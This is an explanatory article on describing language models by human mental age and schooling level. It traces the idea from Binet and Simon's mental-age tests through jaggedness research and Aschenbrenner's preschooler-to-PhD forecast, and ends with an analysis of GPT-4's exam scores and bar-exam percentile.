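# Describing language models by human age and schooling, from "preschooler" to "PhD-level"

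## Mental age, school grades and uneven ability

AI companies and people who forecast AI progress often compare a language model to a person of a certain age or level of schooling, such as a preschooler, a high schooler or someone with a PhD. These stage labels became common from 2024 on, but people have been expressing mental ability in years for more than a century, and psychologists and test publishers have long argued over when this works.

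A language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues, one word or part of a word at a time. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, and the resulting skill at prediction also lets it answer questions, translate or write code. The American company OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in March 2023. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and GPT-3 had 175 billion. OpenAI did not publish a figure for GPT-4.

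Researchers compare language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. The result is usually a percentage, such as 85% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) compares such a score to knowing that a high jumper has cleared 85% of all attempts. Without knowing the heights of the bar, nobody can tell how the jumper will do at two metres. A stage label seems to solve this problem, since an age or a school grade indicates a level of difficulty, as the height of the bar does.

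### How a child gets a mental age

In 1904 a new measure required the Paris schools to identify pupils with intellectual disabilities by examining them one at a time. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon supplied the examination, publishing the first version in 1905 and the last in 1911. *A Method of Measuring the Development of the Intelligence of Young Children* (Binet and Simon, 1915), the English edition of the last version, assigns each test to the age at which a normal child passes it. A three-year-old points to nose, eyes and mouth and repeats two digits. A six-year-old counts thirteen pennies, and an eight-year-old counts backwards from 20 to 0. The tests for twelve-year-olds include defining "charity" and "justice".

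A child's mental age is the age at which the average child does as well on the tests. To calculate it, the examiner finds the highest age for which the child passes every test, then adds one year for every five tests passed above that level. In one of the manual's worked examples, a child passes every test for age four, one for age five, three for six, two for seven, four for eight, three for nine and two for ten. The fifteen tests passed above age four add three years, which gives a mental age of seven. The same child failed three of the five tests for seven-year-olds and passed two of the five for ten-year-olds.

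Binet and Simon knew that such scattered records were normal. They had looked for an order of tests in which each child would pass everything up to some point and fail everything after it, and concluded that none existed. Ten nine-year-olds they examined passed, between them, 44 of 50 tests for their own age and 36 of 50 for age ten. They wrote that counting five tests as a year was therefore a convention, and that another convention would have given noticeably different ages. The ages also depended on which children set the norms. Binet and Simon took theirs from schools in the poorer districts of Paris, and pupils at one private school came out a year and a half ahead on average.

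Another remark in the manual applies fairly well to the output of a language model. One test asks for a sentence containing three given words, and some children produced sentences like "Paris is a great fortune, which has a large stream." Binet and Simon accepted the grammar as proof of a mental age of twelve, but added that the sentences showed very weak judgment.

### Age and grade equivalents

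Modern test publishers use a simpler method. They give a test to a large sample of children and find the typical score at each age or school grade. Anyone who gets the typical score of a ten-year-old receives an age-equivalent score of ten. On the Woodcock-Johnson IV, a widely used American test battery, a grade equivalent of 10.0 in oral vocabulary means that the examinee matched the average tenth grader in the sample, according to Riverside Insights' *WJ IV- Age and Grade Equivalents vs. Standard Scores and Percentile Ranks*. The examinee has not necessarily learned what tenth graders learn, since a fourth grader may reach the same total by making no mistakes on the easier questions.

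The publishers themselves warn customers about these scores. The main trouble is that a year is not a constant unit of ability, because children learn fast when young and slowly later. Pearson's *Interpretation problems of age and grade equivalents* gives figures from a picture-vocabulary test:

| Raw score | Age equivalent | Gain for five more points |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 years 0 months | |
| 55 | 4 years 4 months | 4 months |
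| 165 | 16 years 4 months | |
| 170 | 18 years 2 months | 22 months |

Five points correspond to four months at one end of the scale and almost two years at the other. Pearson notes that age equivalents therefore can't properly be added, subtracted or averaged, and it advises against using them to diagnose or place a child. Some tests stop reporting them early, and one scale of written expression gives none after age 12. The spread within a single grade is also very wide among older pupils. Brookes Publishing's *TILLS Frequently Asked Question* puts the average range by seventh or eighth grade at roughly fifth to tenth grade, so "works at eighth-grade level" covers several years of schooling.

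The concept of mental age also has a logical fault. In *The Mental Age Concept* (1926), the Chicago psychologist L. L. Thurstone pointed out that people use the term in two senses. A mental age of eight may mean the average score of eight-year-olds, or the score whose earners are eight years old on average. These scores are different because age and performance do not correlate perfectly. The children who get the eight-year-olds' average score include quick younger ones and slow older ones, and their ages need not average eight.

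Neither sense of mental age works for adults. If average scores stop rising at 16, 40-year-olds and 16-year-olds have the same average, so that score doesn't correspond to a single age. Thurstone wanted to drop mental age and instead report a percentile, the share of people of the same age whom the person outscores. Among the higher stage labels, "high schooler" can pass for an age norm, but "PhD-level" can't, because there is no age at which the average person performs like someone with a PhD. That label compares a model with a small, selected group who have studied one subject for years.

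A ten-year-old and an adult with a mental age of ten have the same test score but may have little else in common. The US Supreme Court had to consider this in *Penry v. Lynaugh* (1989), when lawyers for Johnny Penry, a man on death row, asked it to forbid the execution of anyone with a mental age of seven or below. An expert witness had put Penry's mental age at six and a half but his social maturity at nine or ten. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor rejected the proposed limit. She wrote that mental age may understate an adult's life experience and overstate the adult's ability to use logic and foresight. She also cited the finding that the average 20-year-old has a mental age of 15. Justice William Brennan, who would have spared all defendants with intellectual disabilities from execution, shared her doubts and thought mental age a less reliable guide to a person's abilities than the clinical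 standards for diagnosis. The Court abandoned the ruling on executions in 2002, but the problems with mental age as a measure remain.

### Why one level still says much about a person

Even so, parents and teachers use ages and grades constantly, and mostly without harm, because human abilities are correlated. People who do better than average on a test of verbal reasoning tend to do better than average with numbers too. Charles Spearman saw this pattern in children's school grades early in the twentieth century, and *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* describes many later replications across cultures. Psychologists call it the positive manifold, and from it they extract a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests.

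Abilities also seem to help each other grow. In *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*, Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues (2017) tested 785 people aged 14 to 25 on vocabulary and on puzzles with visual patterns, and tested 566 of them again about a year and a half later. Those who started with larger vocabularies improved more on the puzzles, and those who started out better at the puzzles gained more vocabulary. A statistical model in which each ability influences the other fitted the data far better than one with a single underlying ability. But the study used only two tests, each given twice, and Kievit and colleagues also cite evidence that different abilities develop in a different order and along differently shaped curves, so the tendency to grow together is a loose one.

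An employer interviewing adults asks about skills in which candidates differ, and assumes that all of them can recognise objects in a room or follow a conversation. Prunty and colleagues argue that nobody can assume this of an AI system, which has neither the evolutionary history nor the childhood that gives people these abilities in common. Most of what a listener infers from "she is ten" comes from such shared abilities, which were never on any test.

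### Jaggedness

Jaggedness means that a system does some hard tasks well but fails at other tasks that people find easy. The word comes from a September 2023 working paper by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues, who gave GPT-4 to management consultants and described a "jagged technological frontier". Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) explains that tasks that look equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of the frontier, with no obvious sign of which side each is on.

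O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, traced the later term "jagged intelligence" to a post of 25 July 2024 by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who wanted a name for models that solve complex mathematics problems but fail to tell which of 9.11 and 9.9 is larger. Mollick replied within three minutes with a link to the 2023 paper, and Karpathy conceded that he might have seen it.

People are uneven too, so a definition of jaggedness needs a baseline. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) propose using the typical human pattern. A model counts as smooth if its strengths and weaknesses match people's, and as more jagged the further it departs from that pattern. For each task, they subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation (a measure of spread), capping the result at three in either direction.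 The model's jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these results across all tasks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on a mathematics contest and 1.02 below it on visual puzzles, giving an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47 above average, giving an index of 0.91. Two tasks are too few to rank models, and Morris and colleagues offer the numbers only as an illustration, but they show that a model can become smoother while improving on every task.

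The consultants encountered unevenness across tasks. Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, list other kinds from earlier work, including cases where a larger model or a longer chain of reasoning does worse. They also asked models for as many distinct ideas as possible on 155 scientific questions. The stronger models produced many ideas on some questions and few on others, and their best subjects differed from model to model. Part of the stronger models' wider spread is probably arithmetic, because the number of ideas can't fall below zero but has no upper limit.

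A model can also be uneven on the same question. To separate the effect of rewording a question from that of repeating it, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, asked four models each question in seven equivalent wordings, five times per wording. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, 6.6% of pairs of answers from Qwen-3 8B, a small Chinese model, had one right and one wrong answer when the wording stayed the same, compared with 17.2% when it changed. Rewording made more difference than repetition in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark tested.

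Averages are a poor guide to this unevenness. Suppose one model always answers the same half of the questions correctly and always fails the rest, while a second has a 50% chance on every question at every attempt. Both average 50%. Researchers write pass@k for the chance of at least one success in k attempts and pass^k for the chance that all k succeed. With five attempts, the first model has 50% on both measures, while the second has a pass@5 of 97% and a pass^5 of 3%. Real pairs are less extreme, but Faghih and colleagues compared 118 pairs of models with nearly equal averages over different wordings and found that, in about half the pairs, the model that did better on "at least one of five" did worse on "all five".

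### Two profiles with the same average

The following example compares two invented capability profiles, each of which gives separate scores for several abilities as age equivalents in years. The scale stops at 18, which here stands for an adult expert.

| Ability | Child | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 9 | 18 |
| Written mathematics | 10 | 16 |
| Following a story | 11 | 9 |
| Counting objects in a picture | 10 | 4 |
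| Tracking objects that move | 10 | 3 |
| Average | 10 | 10 |

The last row averages the rows above it, which Pearson forbids. If the scale had put an expert at 25 instead of 18, the model's average would be 11.4, even though its abilities would be the same. Stage labels involve the same kind of averaging, usually without a table showing the separate values.

A test could have one task for each year of difficulty from 1 to 18 in each ability, 90 tasks in all. For simplicity, this example assumes that the child and the model pass every task up to their level in each ability and none beyond it. Each then passes exactly 50 tasks, as an average level of ten predicts. "Age ten" also predicts success on every task up to year 10 and failure on every task above it. That prediction is wrong for only 2 of the child's 90 results but for 28 of the model's, because the model fails 14 tasks at or below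 year 10 and passes 14 above it.

One ability is also a better guide to the others in the child than in the model. Someone who knows only the child's score for factual knowledge, and assumes the other scores are similar, is never off by more than two years. The same assumption about the model is off by 14 years on counting and 15 on moving objects.

Tasks that require several abilities at once are even harder for the model, because its weakest ability limits the result. One example is counting the thirteen pennies in a photograph, which Binet and Simon placed at age six, and then calculating what they would be worth after ten years of compound interest. The child counts the pennies correctly but cannot calculate the interest, while the model applies the interest formula correctly but gets the wrong answer because it miscounts the pennies.

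## The 2024 essay that called GPT-2 a preschooler and GPT-4 a smart high schooler

The best-known stage labels for language models come from *Situational Awareness* (2024), a book-length series of essays on the future of AI by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. He forecasts in the introduction that machines will "outpace college graduates" by 2025 or 2026, and he compares models to schoolchildren in the opening chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*. Definitions of AGI (artificial general intelligence) vary. Aschenbrenner meant a system that could do the whole job of an AI researcher or engineer, and he thought it "strikingly plausible" that one would exist by 2027.

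The essay described GPT-2 as roughly a preschooler, GPT-3 as an elementary schooler and GPT-4 as a smart high schooler, with four years between the first and the last. It argued that the causes of this progress would produce another jump of the same size by the end of 2027, taking models from the level of a high schooler to that of a PhD or expert.

### The evidence for each stage

Aschenbrenner describes both successes and failures for GPT-2. The model wrote a half-coherent story about unicorns in the Andes, which he admits was heavily cherry-picked, and a passable paragraph about the American Civil War, the best of ten attempts. It could answer very easy questions about a text. But its summaries of articles were barely better than three sentences picked at random, and it had trouble counting to five. His example is GPT-2's list of ten favourite animals, in which the numbering runs from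 1 to 5 and then jumps back to 3.

GPT-3 stayed coherent over several paragraphs, corrected grammar, did very basic arithmetic and wrote simple marketing text that companies would pay for. It could use an invented word in a new sentence, take turns telling a story with a user, and write a little simple code. GPT-4 wrote and debugged complicated programs, solved difficult high-school math competition problems, and scored higher than the vast majority of high schoolers on their exams.

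Aschenbrenner considered what people had found impressive about each model and at what age a child would have impressed them in the same way. Binet and Simon instead recorded what normal children of each age could do. Few preschoolers could write even a poor paragraph about the Civil War, while many can count to five. On Binet and Simon's scale, failing easy tests keeps the mental age down, and passing harder ones raises it only a little. The essay bases the level on successes, even those that took ten attempts, and gives little weight to failures.

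The basis for the comparison also changes between stages. High schoolers take the exams that GPT-4 took, so its scores show where it ranks within a known group of people, the kind of measure Thurstone wanted. The essay's two lower stages, including the comparison of GPT-2 to a preschooler, are impressions not based on test norms.

Aschenbrenner called comparisons between AI and human intelligence "difficult and flawed" and this one "highly imperfect". He described GPT-4 as "still somewhat uneven", far better than smart high schoolers at some tasks and unable to do others. But he thought the raw intelligence was mostly there, and he attributed most of the gaps to what he called hobbling, meaning limits that keep a model from using abilities it already has. GPT-4 had no long-term memory, could use only a few tools, mostly answered without thinking first, and could not work on a project independently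 for a week. Strictly speaking, then, "smart high schooler" describes GPT-4 without these limits, not the version people were using in 2024.

### Counting orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner bases the forecast on a method he calls "counting the OOMs", or orders of magnitude. One OOM is a factor of ten, and half an OOM is roughly a factor of three. He starts with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. He takes his estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends.

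| Model | Training compute, in operations | Increase over the previous model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | about 4 × 10²¹ | |
| GPT-3 (2020) | about 3 × 10²³ | about 2 OOMs |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 8 × 10²⁴ to 4 × 10²⁵ | about 1.5 to 2 OOMs |

Algorithms improved as well. A training method that reaches the same performance with a tenth of the operations has the same effect as ten times more compute. Effective compute multiplies training compute by these algorithmic gains. For image recognition, the gains were about half an OOM a year between 2012 and 2021, and Epoch's researchers found a similar but less certain trend for language models. Aschenbrenner estimated that algorithms added one to two OOMs between GPT-2 and GPT-4, for a total increase in effective compute of 4.5 to 6 OOMs.

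He left unhobbling out of this sum because he had no good way to put it in the same units, though he thought it mattered about as much. He noted that training a small model on people's ratings of its answers made raters like it as much as a model more than 100 times larger without that training. On mathematics problems, having a model write out its reasoning step by step could help more than a tenfold increase in compute. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested successive versions of GPT-4, all built on the same base model, on a set of practical computer tasks. The base model alone scored 5%, the version OpenAI released scored 20%, and a later version with better training and tools scored nearly 40%.

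Aschenbrenner expected the most from the unhobbling that gave models more time to think. He assumed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens (words or parts of words) a minute. At that rate, the few hundred tokens of reasoning that GPT-4 could use well equal a few minutes of human thought, and several million equal months. In the board game Hex, 1.2 OOMs more computation during play had improved results about as much as one OOM more training. If language models behaved similarly, going from hundreds of tokens to millions might help as much as three OOMs more training compute, roughly the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The 100-token figure is a guess based on inner speech, and much human thinking never becomes words.

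From GPT-4 to the end of 2027, he considered an increase of two orders of magnitude in training compute very likely and three plausible, though three would require a computing cluster costing over $100 billion. He expected better algorithms to add the equivalent of one to three more, with two as his best guess. His total was three to six orders of magnitude, with a best guess of about five, or 100,000 times the effective compute of GPT-4. If GPT-4 took three months to train, a company with that much effective compute could train an equally good model in about a minute.

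The best guess of five orders of magnitude (OOMs) is a little higher than the trends behind it imply. Half an OOM a year from computers and half from algorithms add up to four OOMs in four years, a 10,000-fold increase. Reaching five requires either the $100 billion cluster or a count that starts in early 2023 and so covers nearly five years.

Aschenbrenner wrote that developers were running out of text to train on, which was a serious threat to the forecast. Meta had trained Llama 3 on over 15 trillion tokens, and a large public copy of the web held about 30 trillion with duplicates removed. He guessed that companies would get around the shortage but saw "a very real chance" that progress would stall.

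In the last step, Aschenbrenner converts orders of magnitude (OOMs) into schooling. He argues that an increase of about this size had taken models from preschooler to smart high schooler, so another would probably produce models that outperform PhDs and the best experts in a field. Unhobbling would meanwhile turn the chatbot into something like a remote colleague, able to work alone for weeks. He remarks that AI was growing up about three times as fast as a child.

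### Years of age per order of magnitude

The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* finds two expectations in this argument: that another five orders of magnitude are possible by 2027, and that they will bring a comparable increase in what AI can do. Anyone can check the growth in compute against data on chips and training runs, but knowing what a comparable increase in ability would look like requires a way to convert orders of magnitude into stages of childhood.

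One can calculate such a rate by giving each stage an age. Here the preschooler is 4 and the high schooler is 17. Elementary school runs from about 6 to 11, and the essay doesn't specify where in that range GPT-3 falls, so the table uses three ages for it. Aschenbrenner treats the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 as little more than a larger training run, worth two OOMs. All the algorithmic gains therefore fall in the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which comes to between 2.5 and 4 OOMs of effective compute.

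| Age assigned to GPT-3 | Years per OOM, GPT-2 to GPT-3 | Years per OOM, GPT-3 to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.0 | 2.8 to 4.4 |
| 8 | 2.0 | 2.3 to 3.6 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 1.8 to 2.8 |

The ladder has no constant number of years per OOM unless someone chooses the ages to produce one. If GPT-3 is six, the years gained per OOM rise sharply after 2020. If it is ten, they fall. If it is nine, the rate could be constant at 2.5 years per OOM, but the evidence about poems and simple code doesn't favour nine over eight or ten. The rate is also constant only if algorithmic gains are counted. By training compute alone, a nine-year-old GPT-3 gives 2.5 years per OOM before 2020 and between 4 and 5.3 afterwards.

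If one accepts an average rate anyway, 13 years of age over 4.5 to 6 OOMs is 2.2 to 2.9 years per OOM, so five more OOMs would take the 17-year-old to between 28 and 31. Many people have a doctorate by that age, which may be why the next stage sounds right, but most don't. Thurstone's problem with adults also applies, because their average scores may have stopped rising in their teens. If they did, taking the age comparison literally would mean expecting very little improvement from 100,000 times more effective compute.

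Aschenbrenner obviously meant an equal gain in ability, not an equal number of years of age. But children gain much more ability in a year at four than at sixteen, as Pearson's vocabulary scores showed, and the gap between a preschooler and a smart high schooler is enormous. Another gain that large wouldn't necessarily bring a model to PhD level. If anyone could measure such a gain, it might put the model far above any human expert, or still below one in fields where expertise comes from years of practice that nobody writes down.

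A doctorate isn't a developmental stage. A university awards it for original research, and someone who earns one at 30 may reason no better than at 17. A footnote in the essay illustrates this with scores from MATH, a benchmark of problems from high-school mathematics competitions. A computer science PhD student who did not especially like mathematics got about 40%, while a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, got 90%.

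An OOM of effective compute isn't a fixed unit either. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many improved algorithms help more in large training runs than in small ones. In his invented example, a design might improve efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵. The number of OOMs of algorithmic progress between two models therefore depends on the size of run at which one compares their algorithms. Because OOMs and ages both vary as units, an exchange rate between them doesn't mean much.

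### What scaling predicts without a ladder

The claim that models improve as effective compute grows can rest on test scores instead of these conversions. When the MATH benchmark came out in 2021, the best models solved about 5% of the problems, and its creators wrote that simply making models larger would be an impractical way to solve the rest. Professional forecasters expected slow progress, but the best score reached 50% by mid-2022 and was over 90% by the time Aschenbrenner wrote. OpenAI also reported that performance on programming problems had followed a regular curve across six OOMs of compute.

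Curves like these support fairly exact forecasts about particular tests. Aschenbrenner made one about GPQA, a set of difficult science questions on which Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus then scored about 60% and PhDs in the relevant subject about 80%. He expected models to beat the benchmark within a generation or two. People can check this forecast whether or not they agree that GPT-2 was like a preschooler, because it includes a test, a human score and an approximate deadline.

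The essay relies on the ladder when its forecast moves from test scores to the full range of a person's abilities. It predicts a colleague who can plan, correct mistakes and take over someone's job, and a rising score on science questions does not establish all of that. A reader who accepts that GPT-4 is a smart high schooler will probably assume the rest, since smart high schoolers often become capable colleagues about ten years later. That inference works for people because their abilities develop together, but the essay needed evidence that the same is true of models.

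### Objections and replies

Two months after the essay, the security and law outlet Lawfare published *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024), which began by disputing the high-school label. A competent high schooler can do accurate arithmetic with long numbers, learn to drive, and deal with customers at a car dealership without causing a viral disaster. Most would not invent court cases for a legal brief or recommend glue for thickening pizza sauce, as language models had done. But a typical high schooler can't write a grocery list in iambic pentameter. Kannegieter concluded that putting people and models on the same axis hides the differences that limit models.

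A defender of the essay can reply that it concedes the unevenness and predicts that the gaps will close, and several of the gaps described in the article have closed. Kannegieter pointed to ARC, a set of abstract visual puzzles on which the best model scored 43% in July 2024 and people averaged 84%. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's introduction to its flagship model of 2026, reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a later test in the same series. This supports the essay's forecast, and the article was too pessimistic about how long such failures would last. But it is a poor defence of the label, because GPT-4 still could not do those puzzles reliably when the essay called it a smart high schooler. Later models are also still uneven. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that Astra set a record on Epoch's mathematics index but trailed a Claude model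 on its software index.

Kannegieter also doubted that unhobbling would help as much as the essay's argument required. Internet access doesn't teach a model which sources to trust, and reasoning step by step helps only if the model picks the right steps and gets each one right. Kannegieter added that the essay's case for unhobbling consists largely of statements about what could or might happen. That is true of the passages about the future, but the METR results were measurements, and developments over the next few months supported Aschenbrenner's view. He had suggested that a small amount of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, might teach models to plan and correct their own errors. Around September 2024, developers began using such techniques to build what they call reasoning models, with large gains.

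A more awkward problem is that hobbling can be used to excuse almost any failure. If GPT-4 does something no high schooler would do, one can always say that it has the intelligence and only lacks the means to show it. Testing this explanation requires keeping the base model fixed, adding the tools or extra training, and seeing whether the failure goes away. METR's comparison did roughly that, and the result rose eightfold but stayed under 40%. When a failure disappears only in a later and larger model, as many of GPT-4's did, that is evidence of progress but not of hidden ability in GPT-4.

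Another objection is that children are mainly good at learning. A preschooler learns all day from other people, toys and mistakes, and can eventually learn enough to become a researcher, whereas GPT-2 had no way of choosing what to learn next. The essay's expert stage includes AI researchers that learn from experience, so it requires an ability that GPT-2 didn't need to be called a preschooler. One reply is that the labels compare skills at a single moment, and that models do learn in a limited way from material in the prompt. Aschenbrenner mentions that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro learned to translate Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, from a dictionary and a grammar supplied with the request. But the model couldn't turn such lessons into lasting skills, and he listed this among the problems still to solve. The objection is therefore a good reason not to compare models' progress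 to a child's development, though it doesn't show that models can't reach the expert stage.

Finally, Kannegieter found it strange that the essay kept admitting a flaw and then carrying on as before. The best answer is that Aschenbrenner claimed only to extrapolate "roughly, qualitatively" by counting OOMs, and warned that the error bars were large. It was reasonable to extrapolate roughly that models at the end of 2027 would be far better than GPT-4. But the later chapters, in which AI systems take over AI research and speed it up enormously, depend on the more definite claim that the next jump will reach the level of expert researchers and not stop a little short of it.

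### Training compute after GPT-4

OpenAI's model numbers encouraged people to think of each generation as an equal step. For a while the steps were roughly equal in training compute, which OpenAI increased about 100-fold with each whole number, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations to continue this pattern.

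GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, may have been about half of a two-OOM step, which would mean ten times GPT-4's training compute. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations and GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵, only three times as many, but marks both estimates as low in precision. It also estimates that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, which suggests a larger run. If each chip sustained 350 trillion operations a second, about a third of its rated maximum, the total was between 1.1 × 10²⁶ and 5 × 10²⁶, or 5 to 24 times GPT-4's.

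GPT-5, released in August 2025, broke the pattern. Epoch AI thinks its final training run probably used less compute than GPT-4.5's, although OpenAI may have spent more in total, including experiments. Developers had usually put about 100 times as much compute into pre-training, where a model learns to predict text, as into the post-training that follows. New reasoning techniques improved post-training so much that a model could reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. OpenAI was under pressure from competitors and did not have the time, or perhaps the data, to apply these techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, so it applied them to a smaller one. GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, such as programming.

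A year before GPT-6 appeared, Epoch AI predicted that it would use more compute than GPT-4.5. Public evidence since then is thin. The Chinese games site 3DM reported in *GPT-6启用了10万个英伟达顶级AI显卡训练* (2026) that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had spoken of training GPT-6 on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. We can't calculate the total compute without knowing the length of the run, but the number of chips is enough to rule out two more hundredfold increases after GPT-4. Those would have required 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, or about 2 × 10²⁹ operations. If 100,000 chips each sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second, they would take more than 60 years to do that many. In three months they would do about 8 × 10²⁶, less than 40 times GPT-4's total, so by this estimate GPT-6 falls short of even one hundredfold increase.

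The essay's forecast of computing capacity has held up better. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, found that the largest site at the end of 2025 could carry out over 20 such runs each month, and expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to manage over 225 a month by the end of 2027. Three months of training on that entire site would equal at least 675 GPT-4 runs, or 2.8 orders of magnitude, which is within the two to three that Aschenbrenner predicted. Companies have not put all of this capacity into single training runs.

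Aschenbrenner's deadline for the expert stage is also the end of 2027, and his forecast of a remote colleague is still unsettled. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none of six models tested on the organisation's own work in November 2026, including GPT-6.2 Astra, met its standard for an employee. Models have still improved enormously since GPT-4, though without the equal steps in training compute that once came with each new version number. Much of the improvement came from teaching them to reason, which Aschenbrenner had classed as "unhobbling", the part of his account that he never managed to measure in orders of magnitude.

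## GPT-4 on school exams and at work

"Smart high schooler" has more evidence than any other stage label, because high schoolers take exams and OpenAI gave many of the same exams to GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists 34 results and estimates GPT-4's rank among human test-takers for 26 of them. Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay relied on these results.

### Scores and percentiles

OpenAI used publicly available exam papers and did no special training for them. It included any images that came with the questions, and combined multiple-choice and written marks using each exam's public scoring rules. The SAT is an American college admission test. Advanced Placement (AP) exams follow college-level courses taken in high school and are graded from 1 to 5. The bar exam is for future lawyers, the AMC 10 and AMC 12 are mathematics contests for students up to tenth and twelfth grade, and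 Codeforces is a website for programming contests. The table gives OpenAI's scores, with percentiles in brackets.

| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| SAT reading and writing, out of 800 | 670 (87th) | 710 (93rd) |
| SAT math, out of 800 | 590 (70th) | 700 (89th) |
| Bar exam, out of 400 | 213 (10th) | 298 (90th) |
| AP Biology | 4 (62nd–85th) | 5 (85th–100th) |
| AP Calculus BC | 1 (0–7th) | 4 (43rd–59th) |
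| AP English Literature | 2 (8th–22nd) | 2 (8th–22nd) |
| AMC 10, out of 150 | 36 (10th–19th) | 30 (6th–12th) |
| AMC 12, out of 150 | 30 (4th–8th) | 60 (45th–66th) |
| Codeforces rating | 260 (below 5th) | 392 (below 5th) |

GPT-4 got a 5 on nine of the 15 AP exams, a 4 on another four, and a 2 on both English exams. Its average grade would be that of a good student, but a student with such uneven grades would be hard to find. GPT-4 reached the 99th percentile on the verbal part of the GRE, an admission test for graduate school, while its AP English Literature grade put it no higher than the 22nd. It ranked in the top 1% in a semifinal of the US biology olympiad and in the bottom 5% on Codeforces.

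Some of this contrast arises because a percentile depends on who else took the test, and people who enter programming contests are better programmers than most. But GPT-4's AMC results look odd even without percentiles. Each paper has 25 questions with five possible answers, and a contestant gets six points for a right answer, one and a half for a blank and nothing for a wrong answer. GPT-4 scored 30 on the AMC 10, which is the average score for random guessing and less than the 37.5 points a blank paper would get.

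GPT-4 also scored twice as high on the AMC 12 as on the AMC 10, although the AMC 12 is meant for older students. This reversal may be partly luck. If GPT-4 answered every question, it got five right on the AMC 10 and ten on the AMC 12, and a gap of five in 25 questions can arise by chance. A version of GPT-4 that could not see images scored 36 and 48, a much smaller gap. Chance less easily explains why a model that scored 700 in SAT math did no better than guessing on the AMC 10. OpenAI mentioned simple reasoning errors "which do not seem to comport with competence across so many domains".

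### The bar exam

The bar exam result got the most publicity, but later analysis has cast doubt on its percentile. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) first accepted the score of 298 and examined whom GPT-4 had outscored. The organisation that writes the exam publishes no percentiles, and OpenAI cited no source for its figure. The most likely source is a chart for the February 2019 exam in Illinois, which puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. Most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score much lower than first-time candidates, so Martínez changed the comparison group.

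| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

GPT-4's percentile drops in the last row because that row includes only people who passed. Martínez estimates that 31 of every 100 first-time candidates score below 270, the most common passing mark, and 62 score below GPT-4's 298. GPT-4 outscored 31 of the 69 who passed, or 45%, though the article's abstract says 48th percentile. These estimates assume that scores follow a normal distribution. The essay figure for those who passed, the 15th percentile, also assumes that everyone with a low mark on one half of the exam failed the whole, which Martínez admits is implausible. That figure is therefore rough, but GPT-4 clearly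 did much worse on the essays than on the multiple-choice questions.

Martínez then checked the score itself and found that GPT-4 answered 75.6% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, almost the same as the original testers' 75.7%. The essay score is less reliable, because the lawyers who marked the essays had no official marking guide and no training as bar examiners. They compared GPT-4's answers with "good" answers from Maryland whose own scores were unpublished.

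GPT-4's score and rank also depended on the prompt. With only an instruction to answer the question, it got 70.9% right, enough for the 64th percentile among first-time candidates. With worked examples and a carefully written prompt, it got 79.5%, enough for the 87th percentile. Human candidates normally get one set of instructions and one rank.

GPT-4 still did much better on the bar exam than GPT-3.5. *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (December 2022) reported 107 runs of the multiple-choice part with an earlier GPT model, which trailed human candidates by about 17% on average and reached the usual passing rate in only a few subjects. Martínez's figures put GPT-3.5 at the 2nd percentile of first-time candidates and GPT-4 at the 62nd, a gain of 60 points compared with the 80 OpenAI reported.

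### Exam questions in the training data

A language model's training data may contain questions from the exam it is tested on, so a right answer may come from memory. Researchers call this contamination. It matters more for models than for students because the training data include a large part of the public internet, where people post old exam papers with solutions.

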